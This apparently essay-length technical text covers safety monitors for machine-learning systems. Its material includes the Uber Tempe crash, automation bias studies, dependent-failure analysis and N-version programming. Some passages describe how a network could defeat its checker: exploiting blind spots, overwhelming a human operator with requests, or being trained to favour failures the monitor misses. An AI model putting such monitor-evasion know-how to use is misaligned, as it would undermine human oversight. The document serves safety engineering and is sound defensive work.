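The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 s later. The driving system had tracked the pedestrian throughout, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

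Uber was worried about false alarms, so its system waited a second before braking to verify the danger or let the operator take over. After that, it braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits, and never just to reduce the speed of impact. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands.

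Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard car of the same model on a closed course, the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

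The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down at the centre console for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 s without a break. NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Urgent take-overs in experiments took 2.25 s on average, so even an attentive operator would have had little time to spare.

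About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the same operator took control 3 s later. She could respond to an alert, but the system gave none for the pedestrian until 0.2 s before impact. Uber nevertheless relied on its operators to recognise such emergencies themselves, and expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent.

About five months earlier, Uber had also removed a second person from its cars, who sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. A tablet made this easier, so Uber gave the note-taking to the driver, who then occasionally had to look away from the road to use it. The cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

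### Why attention falls when failures are rare

The NTSB describes the operator's distraction before the crash as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than necessary. The research it cites found that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving.

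A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, also among the NTSB's references, tested complacency. In a simplified flight simulator, 24 people steered and managed fuel by hand for four 30-minute sessions while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 or 56 per cent. For the others, it switched between these two rates. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system detected far fewer of the faults it missed than participants with the changing system did. In a second experiment, participants only watched the gauges, and they detected the missed faults well in both conditions. The combination of constant performance and competing tasks seems to have drawn participants' attention away from the gauges in the first experiment. A person on a real shuttle has to watch for months rather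 than half-hour sessions, so the second result doesn't prove that removing other tasks is enough.

Improving the network can therefore make the attendant worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake every 500 hours and the attendant misses one in ten, so one goes uncaught every 5,000 hours. If engineers make the network ten times as reliable, the attendant will almost never see a mistake and might miss half of them. One would then go uncaught every 10,000 hours. These miss rates are invented, but they show how a tenfold improvement in the network could halve the overall risk instead of cutting it to a tenth.

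### How a wrong answer influences the person

A person can also pay full attention and still accept a wrong answer from the machine. Researchers call this *automation bias*, and some of the clearest experiments on it come from medicine. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

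Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second; after adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group's average includes the three cases without deliberate errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three.

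Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the results don't show whether the physicians would have done better without it. But the errors still had an effect, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore the AI.

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and that 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. It also reports that the least experienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The AI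 was simulated, and its error rate of 12 in 40 may be quite different from that of a tool in use.

Wrong suggestions can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists looked at cancers less often and for less time when the AI had wrongly marked the case as free of cancer. The median share of cancers they found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. The network's mistake therefore makes radiologists look less carefully at the cancers that the designer is relying on them to catch.

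### When a person is an independent check

On the shuttle, a remote operator's screen might show a map with a symbol for every object the network has detected. If the network misses the kneeling worker, the map shows an empty road, and even an attentive operator would let the shuttle continue, so the operator's judgement adds nothing to the network's. Raw video gives the operator a chance to see the worker, although a low sun that dazzles the shared camera will also spoil the video. An attendant looking through the windscreen doesn't depend on the camera.

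Independence also requires people to make their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is a *blind* review, unlike a *prompted* one, where the machine's answer is visible from the start. The remote operator could watch the video and answer "Is the road clear?" before the network's answer appears. A program would then release the shuttle only if both answers were "yes".

The program also has to keep the first answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after receiving AI feedback. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, so some of them gave up correct answers. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammography experiment, which might mean that committing to an answer first offers some protection. But the experiments also differed in their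 tasks, participants and kind of feedback, which could also explain the smaller losses.

When the AI was right, the same feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points. On these figures, letting people change their answers after seeing the AI's improves average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. So a hospital that wants the most accurate diagnoses overall has good reason to show its doctors the AI's answer. Someone who needs a check on the AI's rare mistakes should keep the answer each doctor gave before seeing the AI's and recheck every case where the two disagree, for instance by asking a second doctor.

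Explanations from the AI aren't a reliable substitute for a blind review. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify. That is a problem for designers who want a person to check the network where no conventional program can.

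### Five ways to involve a person

How much a person can contribute depends on what prompts them to act and how long the machine can wait.

| Arrangement | What prompts the person | Time available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Only what they notice themselves | Usually seconds | Dangers that arise while attention lapses |
| Approval of single decisions | Every decision the machine proposes | As long as the machine can wait | Wrong proposals that look plausible |
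| Response to alarms | A signal from a program or the machine | The time between the alarm and the harm | Dangers that trigger no alarm |
| Remote assistance | A question from the machine | As long as the machine can wait safely | Mistakes the network doesn't recognise |
| Periodic inspection | A schedule | Hours or days | The failure that is happening now |

In 2026, Level 2 driving still depends on the driver supervising the car continuously, although cars increasingly monitor the driver too. Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers.

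Some cars with more automation rely on an alarm instead. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver can stop watching the road until the car requests a take-over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least 10 s before it begins to stop by itself. The shuttle would need 115.5 m to stop if its attendant took the full 10 s to respond. The regulation can allow this much time because the car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can stop without the driver.

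An alarm for the kneeling worker would make little sense, because a program that can detect the worker reliably enough to sound an alarm can also brake the shuttle, saving the seconds a person would need to react. Alarms are more useful when the danger develops slowly and the right response requires judgement, as with an unexplained rise in the shuttle's battery temperature.

Operators of driverless taxis use remote assistance. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, its software can request information or advice from a person at another location while it continues to drive. This suits roadworks or a blocked street, where the car can wait for an answer. As a check on the network, remote assistance has a serious gap, because a network that wrongly classifies the road as clear with high confidence won't trigger a request. The shuttle's designer can close part of this gap by having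 a conventional program send the request, for instance whenever the scanner detects an object that the network hasn't.

Having a person approve each decision avoids this gap because the person sees every case, whether or not the network is uncertain, but the machine has to wait each time. If doctors or operators have to approve hundreds of proposals a day and nearly all are correct, they can start approving out of habit. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a high workload, complex tasks and time pressure all make automation bias more likely. Designers should therefore require approval only for decisions that are few enough for a person to consider properly, such as driving on after a marshal's signal.

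Periodic inspection can find a failure that recurs, though it can't stop the shuttle. Suppose the shuttle runs 50 hours a week and passes dangerously close to somebody five times in that time. An inspector who watches a random tenth of the video has a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these incidents in the first week and an 88 per cent chance within four weeks. The inspections help in deciding whether to retrain the network or lower the shuttle's speed limit. Uber could have used its videos in the same way to discover that operators were looking at their phones.

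### The credit for answering an alarm

Engineers at chemical plants often use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) to estimate how much safeguards, including human responses, reduce risk. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply this by each protective layer's probability of failure on demand. For an operator who responds to an alarm, they commonly use 0.1, or one failure in ten. If a control fault would overfill a tank once in 10 years, the operator's response reduces this to once in 100 years. This tenfold reduction is about the most that analysts usually claim for an operator's response.

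The 0.1 is a convention, and a plant can use it only if it meets several conditions. The sensor and the alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure they are meant to detect. An operator must always be present to respond, and the alarm must stand out from others and require one clear action that the operator has practised. The plant must also test the alarm and keep records that an auditor can check. Above all, the operator needs enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and complete the action before the harm occurs. Company rules differ, but a common minimum is about 10 minutes for an action in the control room, with more time if the operator has to go out to a valve.

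A second alarm for the same operator doesn't normally count as another tenfold reduction in risk, because someone who has misunderstood the first alarm or left the room will probably fail to respond to the second one as well.

This credit doesn't apply to the attendant stopping the shuttle in front of a worker, because the attendant has only a few seconds and no alarm. In 10 minutes at 10 m/s, the shuttle would travel 6 km. A designer who enters 0.1 for "attendant presses stop button" would be using a value from a different kind of task. The credit might be justified for responding to a rising battery temperature, if a separate sensor triggers the alarm and the attendant has at least 10 minutes to park the shuttle and get everyone out.

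### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.

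As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies in its operation, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

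For the shuttle, a stop button and a training course would satisfy the most visible parts of this list. But Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and a button is of little use if the attendant needs 42.7 m to stop the shuttle and a worker comes into view at 30 m. The article sets no reaction time and no minimum share of failures that the overseer must detect, so the provider has to set and justify those figures. It also doesn't require anyone to watch continuously. A provider could argue that a laser scanner and brake should stop the shuttle for people on the road, while a remote operator oversees decisions that can wait.

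The duty concerning automation bias offers limited protection, since the physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI critically and still followed some of its errors. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have *separately* verified it. This is close to having each person review the identification without knowing the other's conclusion, although both may already know the machine's.

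### Improving the odds

The NTSB considers people "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Defenders of human oversight can accept this and still propose changing the conditions people work under, usually through better training, attention monitoring, more time or a narrower task.

Training has the weakest evidence of being enough on its own. Uber's operator had completed a three-week programme that included practice with dummy pedestrians, and the company instructed operators to keep their hands near the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Practice does make people faster, as the second take-overs in the experiments show. The company running the shuttle could therefore stage a failure from time to time, with a dummy on the road and the scanner's brake ready to act. With such drills, the attendant would also see failures more often. Airports similarly use software that inserts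 images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert.

Attention monitoring directly addresses the failure in Tempe. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Such a system cannot detect whether operators understand what they see. Uber also brought back the second person and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. NTSB judged that these measures only began to address the deficiencies.

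The monitor can use the camera to limit the shuttle's speed as well as to sound a chime. If the attendant looks away for 2 s, a conventional program could slow the shuttle to 5 m/s and restore the higher limit once the attendant is watching again. At 5 m/s and with an average take-over time, the shuttle stops in 18.2 m instead of 42.7 m. Slowing down delays the passengers, but it doesn't rely on the attendant to correct the lapse.

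Giving people more time works only if the machine is safe while it waits for them. Uber also reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing emergency braking in its own system. After these changes, Uber no longer relied on the operator alone for protection in the final second, which had always been the wrong job for a person.

Narrowing the person's task helps the shuttle's designer most. The designer can leave solid obstacles to the scanner and ask a person only about the marshal's signal, rather than asking an attendant to watch for anything that might go wrong over an entire shift. The operator sees the raw video without the network's interpretation, and a program keeps the brakes on until the operator answers, so a distracted operator only delays the shuttle. An operator who misreads the signal can still send the shuttle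 under the crane, so the decision should be made by someone who knows the site and its signals.

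## Establishing that the monitor is independent

A remote operator who judges raw video doesn't rely on the network's interpretation of the scene but still depends on the network's camera. A laser scanner doesn't need the camera, but it may draw power from the same battery as the network. Before calling a monitor independent, the designer has to look for shared dependencies like these and deal with each one.

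Suppose the shuttle's network gives a dangerous command in 1 situation out of 10,000, and the scanner, braking program or brake fails in 1 out of 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen in 1 situation out of 10 million. If a voltage dip also freezes the last drive command and restarts the monitor's processor once in a million situations, joint failures become 11 times as frequent. A better braking rule would not prevent the failures caused by these dips.

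ISO 26262 distinguishes two kinds of dependent failure. In a common cause failure, one event makes both elements fail, as the voltage dip does. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes the other's, for example when the network's software overwrites the monitor's memory. Under the standard, two elements have *freedom from interference* if no dangerous cascading failure is possible between them, and they are independent if no dangerous common cause failure is possible either.

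### What a network and its monitor can share

Shared power supplies and chips are the easiest connections to find. An engineer traces the wiring diagram back from the monitor and from the network until the lines meet. A failure at or beyond that point can disable both. Two computers that share no wiring can still fail together if they are close enough for a leaking coolant hose to soak both. Aircraft engineers therefore divide the aircraft into zones and go through a checklist for the equipment in each, covering drainage, clearance around hoses and possible damage during maintenance. The designer can remove a connection by separating the parts, or keep it and make its failure harmless, for example by having springs apply the shuttle's brakes whenever the power drops, so that a flat battery stops the shuttle.

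A timing fault is harder to notice because the monitor appears to work. If a clock stalls or a cable drops messages, the braking program may keep evaluating an old scan. At 10 m/s, a scan that is half a second old can make an obstacle seem 5 m further away than it is. Engineers can test for this by freezing the scanner data and checking whether the shuttle brakes. The program should use its own clock to reject old scans. A *watchdog*, a separate timer circuit, should apply the brakes if the program stops running.

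Measurements shared by the machine-learning component and its monitor can mislead both, even when every part works. To find them, engineers trace each of the monitor's inputs back to its physical source, including maps and calibration files. The 3 m/s cap at the loading dock, for instance, depends on the position estimate. Engineers can shift this estimate by 8 m to test whether the monitor detects the error. A magnet in the road 20 m before the dock would give the monitor a position that doesn't depend on the map. Different kinds of sensors can also fail together if they sit behind the same windscreen and mud covers it. Synergistic Simplex requires that no chain of functions link a borrowed output to obstacle detection, but checking this condition wouldn't reveal that the sensors share a windscreen.

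The two designs can also share a wrong assumption. Suppose the shuttle's requirements state that people on the road stand or walk. The data team then collects no images of crouching people, and the safety team mounts a scanner with a single horizontal beam plane 1 m above the ground, which passes above a worker who kneels and bends forward. Both devices miss the worker, even though they have no parts in common. A wiring diagram doesn't show a shared assumption, so engineers have to list what each design assumes and check both lists against observations and accident reports from the site. The best protection is to derive the monitor from the hazard, which is hitting anything solid, instead of from the network's specification.

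Shared assumptions often come from shared people and data. A conventional program isn't trained, but its engineers may tune its rain filter on the same recordings used to train the network. If those recordings contain no steam, nobody has prepared either design for it. Project records show who wrote each requirement and which recordings each team used. A second team with its own recordings reduces the overlap. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman calls for a different kind of independence, outside oversight of both the design team and the manufacturer, because cost and schedule pressure tempt people to cut corners. An outside reviewer may notice a shared assumption, but the two designs still need separate power supplies.

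The last kind of dependence is control, in which the network can delay, overwrite or switch off the monitor. In the Tempe crash, for instance, Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Engineers can find this kind of dependence by listing every message, memory area and switch through which the network's side of the system can affect the monitor or the brake. They then remove the ones the monitor doesn't need, and wire the brake so that a stop command always overrides a drive command.

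Training can also undermine the monitor's independence. If engineers train the network in a simulator that includes the monitor, and penalise every intervention, training favours whatever the monitor doesn't flag, including dangerous behaviour that it misses. Engineers can reduce this effect by penalising simulated collisions and near misses, whether or not the monitor intervened.

### One computer or two

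The network and the monitor can run on one computer if a hypervisor gives each its own memory and its own share of the processor. Memory protection keeps the network from overwriting the monitor's switching distance. Delays are harder to prevent, because processor cores usually share the connection to main memory, and a network that moves a lot of data can slow down a monitor running on another core. If a check takes 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s, the shuttle travels another 2 m before it brakes. The designer should therefore ask for the longest time a check takes while a test program saturates the memory connection.

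Even a perfect hypervisor provides only freedom from interference. A broken chip or an overheated case can still stop the monitor while the last drive command remains in effect. Two computers with separate power supplies remove these common causes, but they may still use the same type of chip, with the same design fault, and one faulty software update can reach both at once. They also have to exchange messages, so the monitor must treat a missing message as a fault.

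For the shuttle, a second computer is worth the money because the braking program is short enough to run on a small, cheap processor. A monitor that has to simulate several manoeuvres at every step may have to share the network's larger computer, and its designer then has more to prove to establish that the monitor is independent.

### How a dependent-failure analysis proceeds

The analysis turns this list into a record that an assessor can check. It has five steps:

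1. Engineers state the combined failure they want to rule out. For the shuttle, the network drives towards a person and the brake doesn't engage.
2. They go through the possible connections, including shared resources and inputs, the common environment, identical parts, communication, and common people or tools.
3. For each connection, they look for a single event that would produce the combined failure. If they find none, they record why.
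4. They remove the connection, make its failure safe, or add something that detects the failure in time.
5. They cause the event on purpose and check that the shuttle still stops.

The third step takes the most judgement, since engineers can record only the events they think of. They also have to repeat part of the analysis after changing the network, because a larger network may slow down the monitor even if the wiring is the same.

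The table applies the analysis to a first design in which everything runs on one computer.

| Shared in the first design | Event that defeats the monitor | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | A voltage dip freezes the drive command and restarts the braking program | Springs apply the brakes when the voltage drops | Worn springs |
| Computer | The network's memory traffic delays a check | A small separate computer with a watchdog | A faulty update that reaches both computers |
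| Windscreen | Mud blinds the camera and the scanner | The scanner moves outside, and the program brakes if too few beams return | Road spray that reaches both sensors |
| Position estimate | The cap at the loading dock takes effect 8 m too late | A magnet in the road | Roadworks that remove the magnet |
| Assumption that people stand or walk | Both designs miss a kneeling worker | A scanner with several beam planes and a rule that covers any solid object | Objects too low for the scanner |
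| Recordings for training and tuning | A cloud of steam hides a worker from both | Separate recordings from a whole year | Conditions that didn't occur that year |
| Message that an object is harmless | The program ignores a real obstacle | Engineers delete the message | More needless stops |

Few changes remove a dependency completely, so the designer has to decide whether each remaining event, listed in the last column, is rare enough to accept.

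### Assuming the worst of the network

Engineers often call the network's side of such a design the *doer* and the monitor the *checker*. As in the Simplex architecture, only the checker is supposed to need the most rigorous development. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) propose a test of whether a design achieves this. Engineers assume that the doer, including all software, sensors and actuators not classed as safety-related, tries to cause harm in the worst possible way and with full knowledge of the design. If it could succeed, the doer is safety-relevant, and engineers must develop it to a sufficiently high standard. Anyone who argues that such an outcome is unlikely in practice needs strong evidence.

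Nobody can list the mistakes a trained network will make, so the test has the designer consider every command the network could give. It doesn't imply that the network has intentions.

If the shuttle's network commands full speed towards a worker ahead, the brake stops the shuttle. But the network could also swing the shuttle sideways into somebody standing next to it, outside the scanner's view. It could brake so hard that standing passengers fall, since the monitor checks only for too little braking. It could also accelerate and brake repeatedly until the brakes overheat and can no longer reach the 4 m/s² used to calculate the switching distance. The designer can add scanners at the sides, a limit on ordinary braking and a temperature sensor on the brakes. The test also works for human monitors, since a network that can send a remote operator 200 requests an hour can make the operator miss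 the important one.

In a longer excerpt on the blog Safe Autonomy (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black describe designs that fail the test. Some rely on a *heartbeat*, a regular signal meant to show that the doer is working, but a timer can keep sending it after much of the doer's software has crashed. Self-tests are also inadequate, because at best they show that the doer is operating as designed, and the design itself may be unsafe.

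Another mistake is to let the doer overrule the checker. Designers are tempted to do this because a simple checker stops the machine too often. If steam from a vent keeps triggering the shuttle's brake, engineers might let the network report that the obstacle is only steam. The network could then switch off the protection when it misclassifies a worker as steam. Koopman, Kane and Black see no way to avoid the trade-off between preventing needless stops and keeping the checker simple. Certified Control has the controller submit sensor readings as evidence, but it doesn't let the controller overrule the monitor, because the monitor checks the evidence itself.

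Information can flow more safely in the other direction, from the monitor to the system it checks, as it does in Synergistic Simplex. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, describes a design in which the monitor sends its map of free space to the driving system. The driving system then plans its path only through areas that are free on both maps, and the monitor checks that path against its own map. The paper uses a model checker, a program that searches a formal model for violations, to prove that this prevents false alarms. However, the proof assumes that the driving system and the two parts of the monitor fail independently, and it leaves missed detections to other measures, such as diverse design and certification.

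Almost every real checker fails the test if a designer takes it literally. Suppose the scanner misses one worker in 1,000. A doer with full knowledge of the design would drive at exactly that worker. A "yes" therefore shows what the designer is assuming about the network, in this case that it won't seek out the scanner's blind spots, and doesn't always mean that the design is bad. That assumption is reasonable only if the network and the scanner don't fail in the same situations, and a designer can't determine this by analyzing wires and messages.

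### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They defined two failures as independent if knowing that one has occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. Many engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs, a method called *N-version programming*.

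Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide whether simulated radar reflections justified launching an interceptor missile. Each first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they wouldn't filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with a reference program's.

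The programs were reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, joint failures would have occurred on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

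Some pairs were much worse than this average suggests. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. Given their failure rates, they would have shared about 0.3 failures by chance. If the second program had been monitoring the first, it would have missed every one of the first program's failures. Another pair, also from different universities, failed 1,149 and 9,656 times but shared only 15 failures, close to the 11 expected by chance. Separating the programmers therefore didn't determine how well one program could have checked another.

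Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the comparison. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which engineers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

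A second program can still be useful despite this result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.004 per cent for voting groups of three programs, about one-eighteenth of the average for single programs. The individual failure rates imply that the groups would have failed about 0.0001 per cent of the time if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who had assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate nearly fortyfold.

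The experiment started a long dispute. In their reply, Knight and Leveson quote criticism from Algirdas Avižienis, the computer scientist whose definitions of fault and failure the field still uses, and his colleagues. The critics objected to the use of "classroom programmers", a casual development process and too little testing, and expected a rigorous process to remove most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

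Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The study of six programs hadn't reported how often that happened. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a process close to the critics' own and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. One of the critics, Michael Lyu, later worked with Cai and Vouk on another comparison, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic".

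Knight and Leveson needed only one clear case to show that separately developed programs don't always fail independently. The critics were right that one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, can't show how often industrial programs fail together, and Knight and Leveson said so themselves.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Using the same specification and models from several companies, they obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller. Voting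 among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the shuttle's engineers have one AI system write the braking program and another write the software around the network, they should expect the two to share some mistakes.

### When the monitor is also a trained network

TR 5469 lists ways to make redundant AI components more diverse besides using different training data, hardware and kinds of AI. Different teams can build the components, using separate labelling rules and formulating the problem differently. The components can also use different sensors and self-checks.

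Only some of these measures help with the kneeling worker. Changing the hardware doesn't help, and a second team may forget crouching people too. New training data helps only if it includes crouching people. A different formulation is more promising. The driving network might learn from images of upright people, while the monitor learns to estimate how far the ground ahead is clear. A thermal camera would add information that an ordinary camera doesn't capture.

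The Bureau of Indian Standards text also describes training several models independently so that they are unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. Experience with programs gives little reason to assume that independent training achieves this. The text does call for evidence when redundancy is part of the safety argument, and suggests using verification, validation and simulation to show that the networks have no common cause failures. However, a simulated site without kneeling workers can't reveal that both networks miss them.

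*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the failures of programs written by different language models overlap. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. On average, 65.9 per cent of the pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8 per cent.

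Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independence would have allowed, but only 27 per cent when one model had written all three. Using different models helped, but no combination was more reliable than the best single model. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. Programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault, so a low overlap between two programs' failures in one set of tests doesn't prove that their designs are diverse.

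These percentages describe programs that AI models wrote, and don't apply to networks that look for people in camera images. The result for edge cases is still a warning, because a monitor matters most in unusual situations. The shuttle's designer has to measure the overlap by running both networks on the same situations. Suppose that in 100,000 situations containing a person, the driving network misses 200 people and the monitor misses 500. If the misses were independent, the networks would share 200 × 500/100,000 = 1 miss on average. If they share 60, the monitor misses 30 per cent of the people the driving network misses, although its overall miss rate is 0.5 per cent.

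Even this count does not catch errors in the labels. If the labellers and both networks all miss a worker behind a fence, the test counts both networks as correct. Someone with different instructions should therefore relabel part of the test set, ideally using data from another sensor.

TR 5469 gives an example of a learned monitor that is especially dependent on the network it checks. Engineers train a second, simpler network on the first one's outputs, an arrangement known as *student–teacher*, and use it with labelled data to predict how reliable an output is. This can help with images unlike those in training, because the two networks may disagree on them. But if the first network has learned to treat a kneeling worker as clear road, the second learns the same answer from it, and their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. The labelled data can correct this only if it contains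 kneeling workers. The designer can use such a monitor as an extra source of warnings, but shouldn't count it as an independent check.

### Whether a conventional monitor is independent by nature

A conventional program isn't trained, so it is partly independent of the neural network it monitors. The program doesn't inherit mistakes from the network's labels or training images unless engineers used that data to tune it. Retraining the network doesn't change the program, and a slight change to a camera image that flips the network's output doesn't affect a program that measures distances with a laser.

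However, all 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs were conventional, and they failed together about ten times as often as they would have by chance. The lack of training data therefore isn't enough to show that a monitor is independent. The shuttle's braking program does have an advantage over those 27, which all solved the same problem and could fail on the same hard parts, whereas the braking program only has to detect something solid, whatever its posture.

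A monitor can depend on the network it checks even if the monitor is a conventional program. It can lose power when the network does, use the network's position estimate, rest on the same wrong assumption or shut down at the network's command. A conventional program that reads the network's list of detected objects may be less independent than a second neural network with its own radar and computer, although the second network would be harder to verify. Engineers therefore have to assess a monitor's independence separately from how well they can verify it.

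Some situations are difficult for both the machine-learning component and its monitor, even if the two share nothing. At dusk, a worker in black clothing is hard to see in a camera image, and dark fabric may also reflect too little of the scanner's light. The designer can test for this by placing dummies in dark work clothes on the road at dusk and recording how far away each sensor detects them. If both detect them too late, the site can require reflective vests, which help both sensors. The shuttle's safety then depends on everyone wearing one.

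## Measuring how much risk the check removes

To judge whether the shuttle is safe enough, its designer needs to know how often the network and the monitor both fail because of conditions such as black clothing at dusk. That depends on the share of the network's dangerous failures that the monitor catches.

### Diagnostic coverage

IEC 61508 has a measure of this kind for hardware. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of a component's dangerous failures that automatic tests detect while the machine is running:

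diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures.

Suppose the chips in the shuttle's brake computer fail dangerously 10 times per million hours, and self-tests detect nine of these failures. The coverage is then 90 per cent, and one undetected dangerous failure per million hours remains. The standard lists common self-tests and limits the coverage a designer can claim for each to 60 per cent (low), 90 per cent (medium) or 99 per cent (high). A parity bit, which detects a single flipped bit in memory, rates as low, while two processors that compare their results can rate as high.

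These bands don't apply to a network's errors. If both processors run the shuttle's network, comparing their outputs reveals almost none of the errors that come from training.

The measure also relies on knowledge that engineers have about hardware but not about networks. They know how a chip can break and how often each fault occurs, and they can inject each fault to see whether the self-test detects it. Nobody has a comparable list of faults and their frequencies for a trained network. A broken chip usually stays broken, so a test that runs every few minutes can often detect the fault before the shuttle needs to brake. The network's error appears only as the shuttle approaches the kneeling worker, so the monitor has a second or two to detect it. A network and its monitor may also perform poorly in the same situations, whereas a chip isn't especially likely to break in a way its self-test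 misses.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) defines a monitor's coverage as the number of crashes it prevents divided by the number the controller would have caused without it. Detecting the worker too late to stop the shuttle therefore does not count toward coverage.

### Why multiplying the failure rates is misleading

A designer who knows how often the network fails and how often the monitor misses a danger may want to multiply the two. The product is correct only if the failures are independent, which Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that nobody can take for granted. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, quote the general formula, which Littlewood and Miller derived:

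P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here pA is the share of all situations in which the network fails, and pB is the share in which the monitor would miss the danger. θA and θB are the same probabilities for one kind of situation, such as a worker kneeling at dusk. The covariance, Cov, is positive if θA and θB tend to be high in the same situations.

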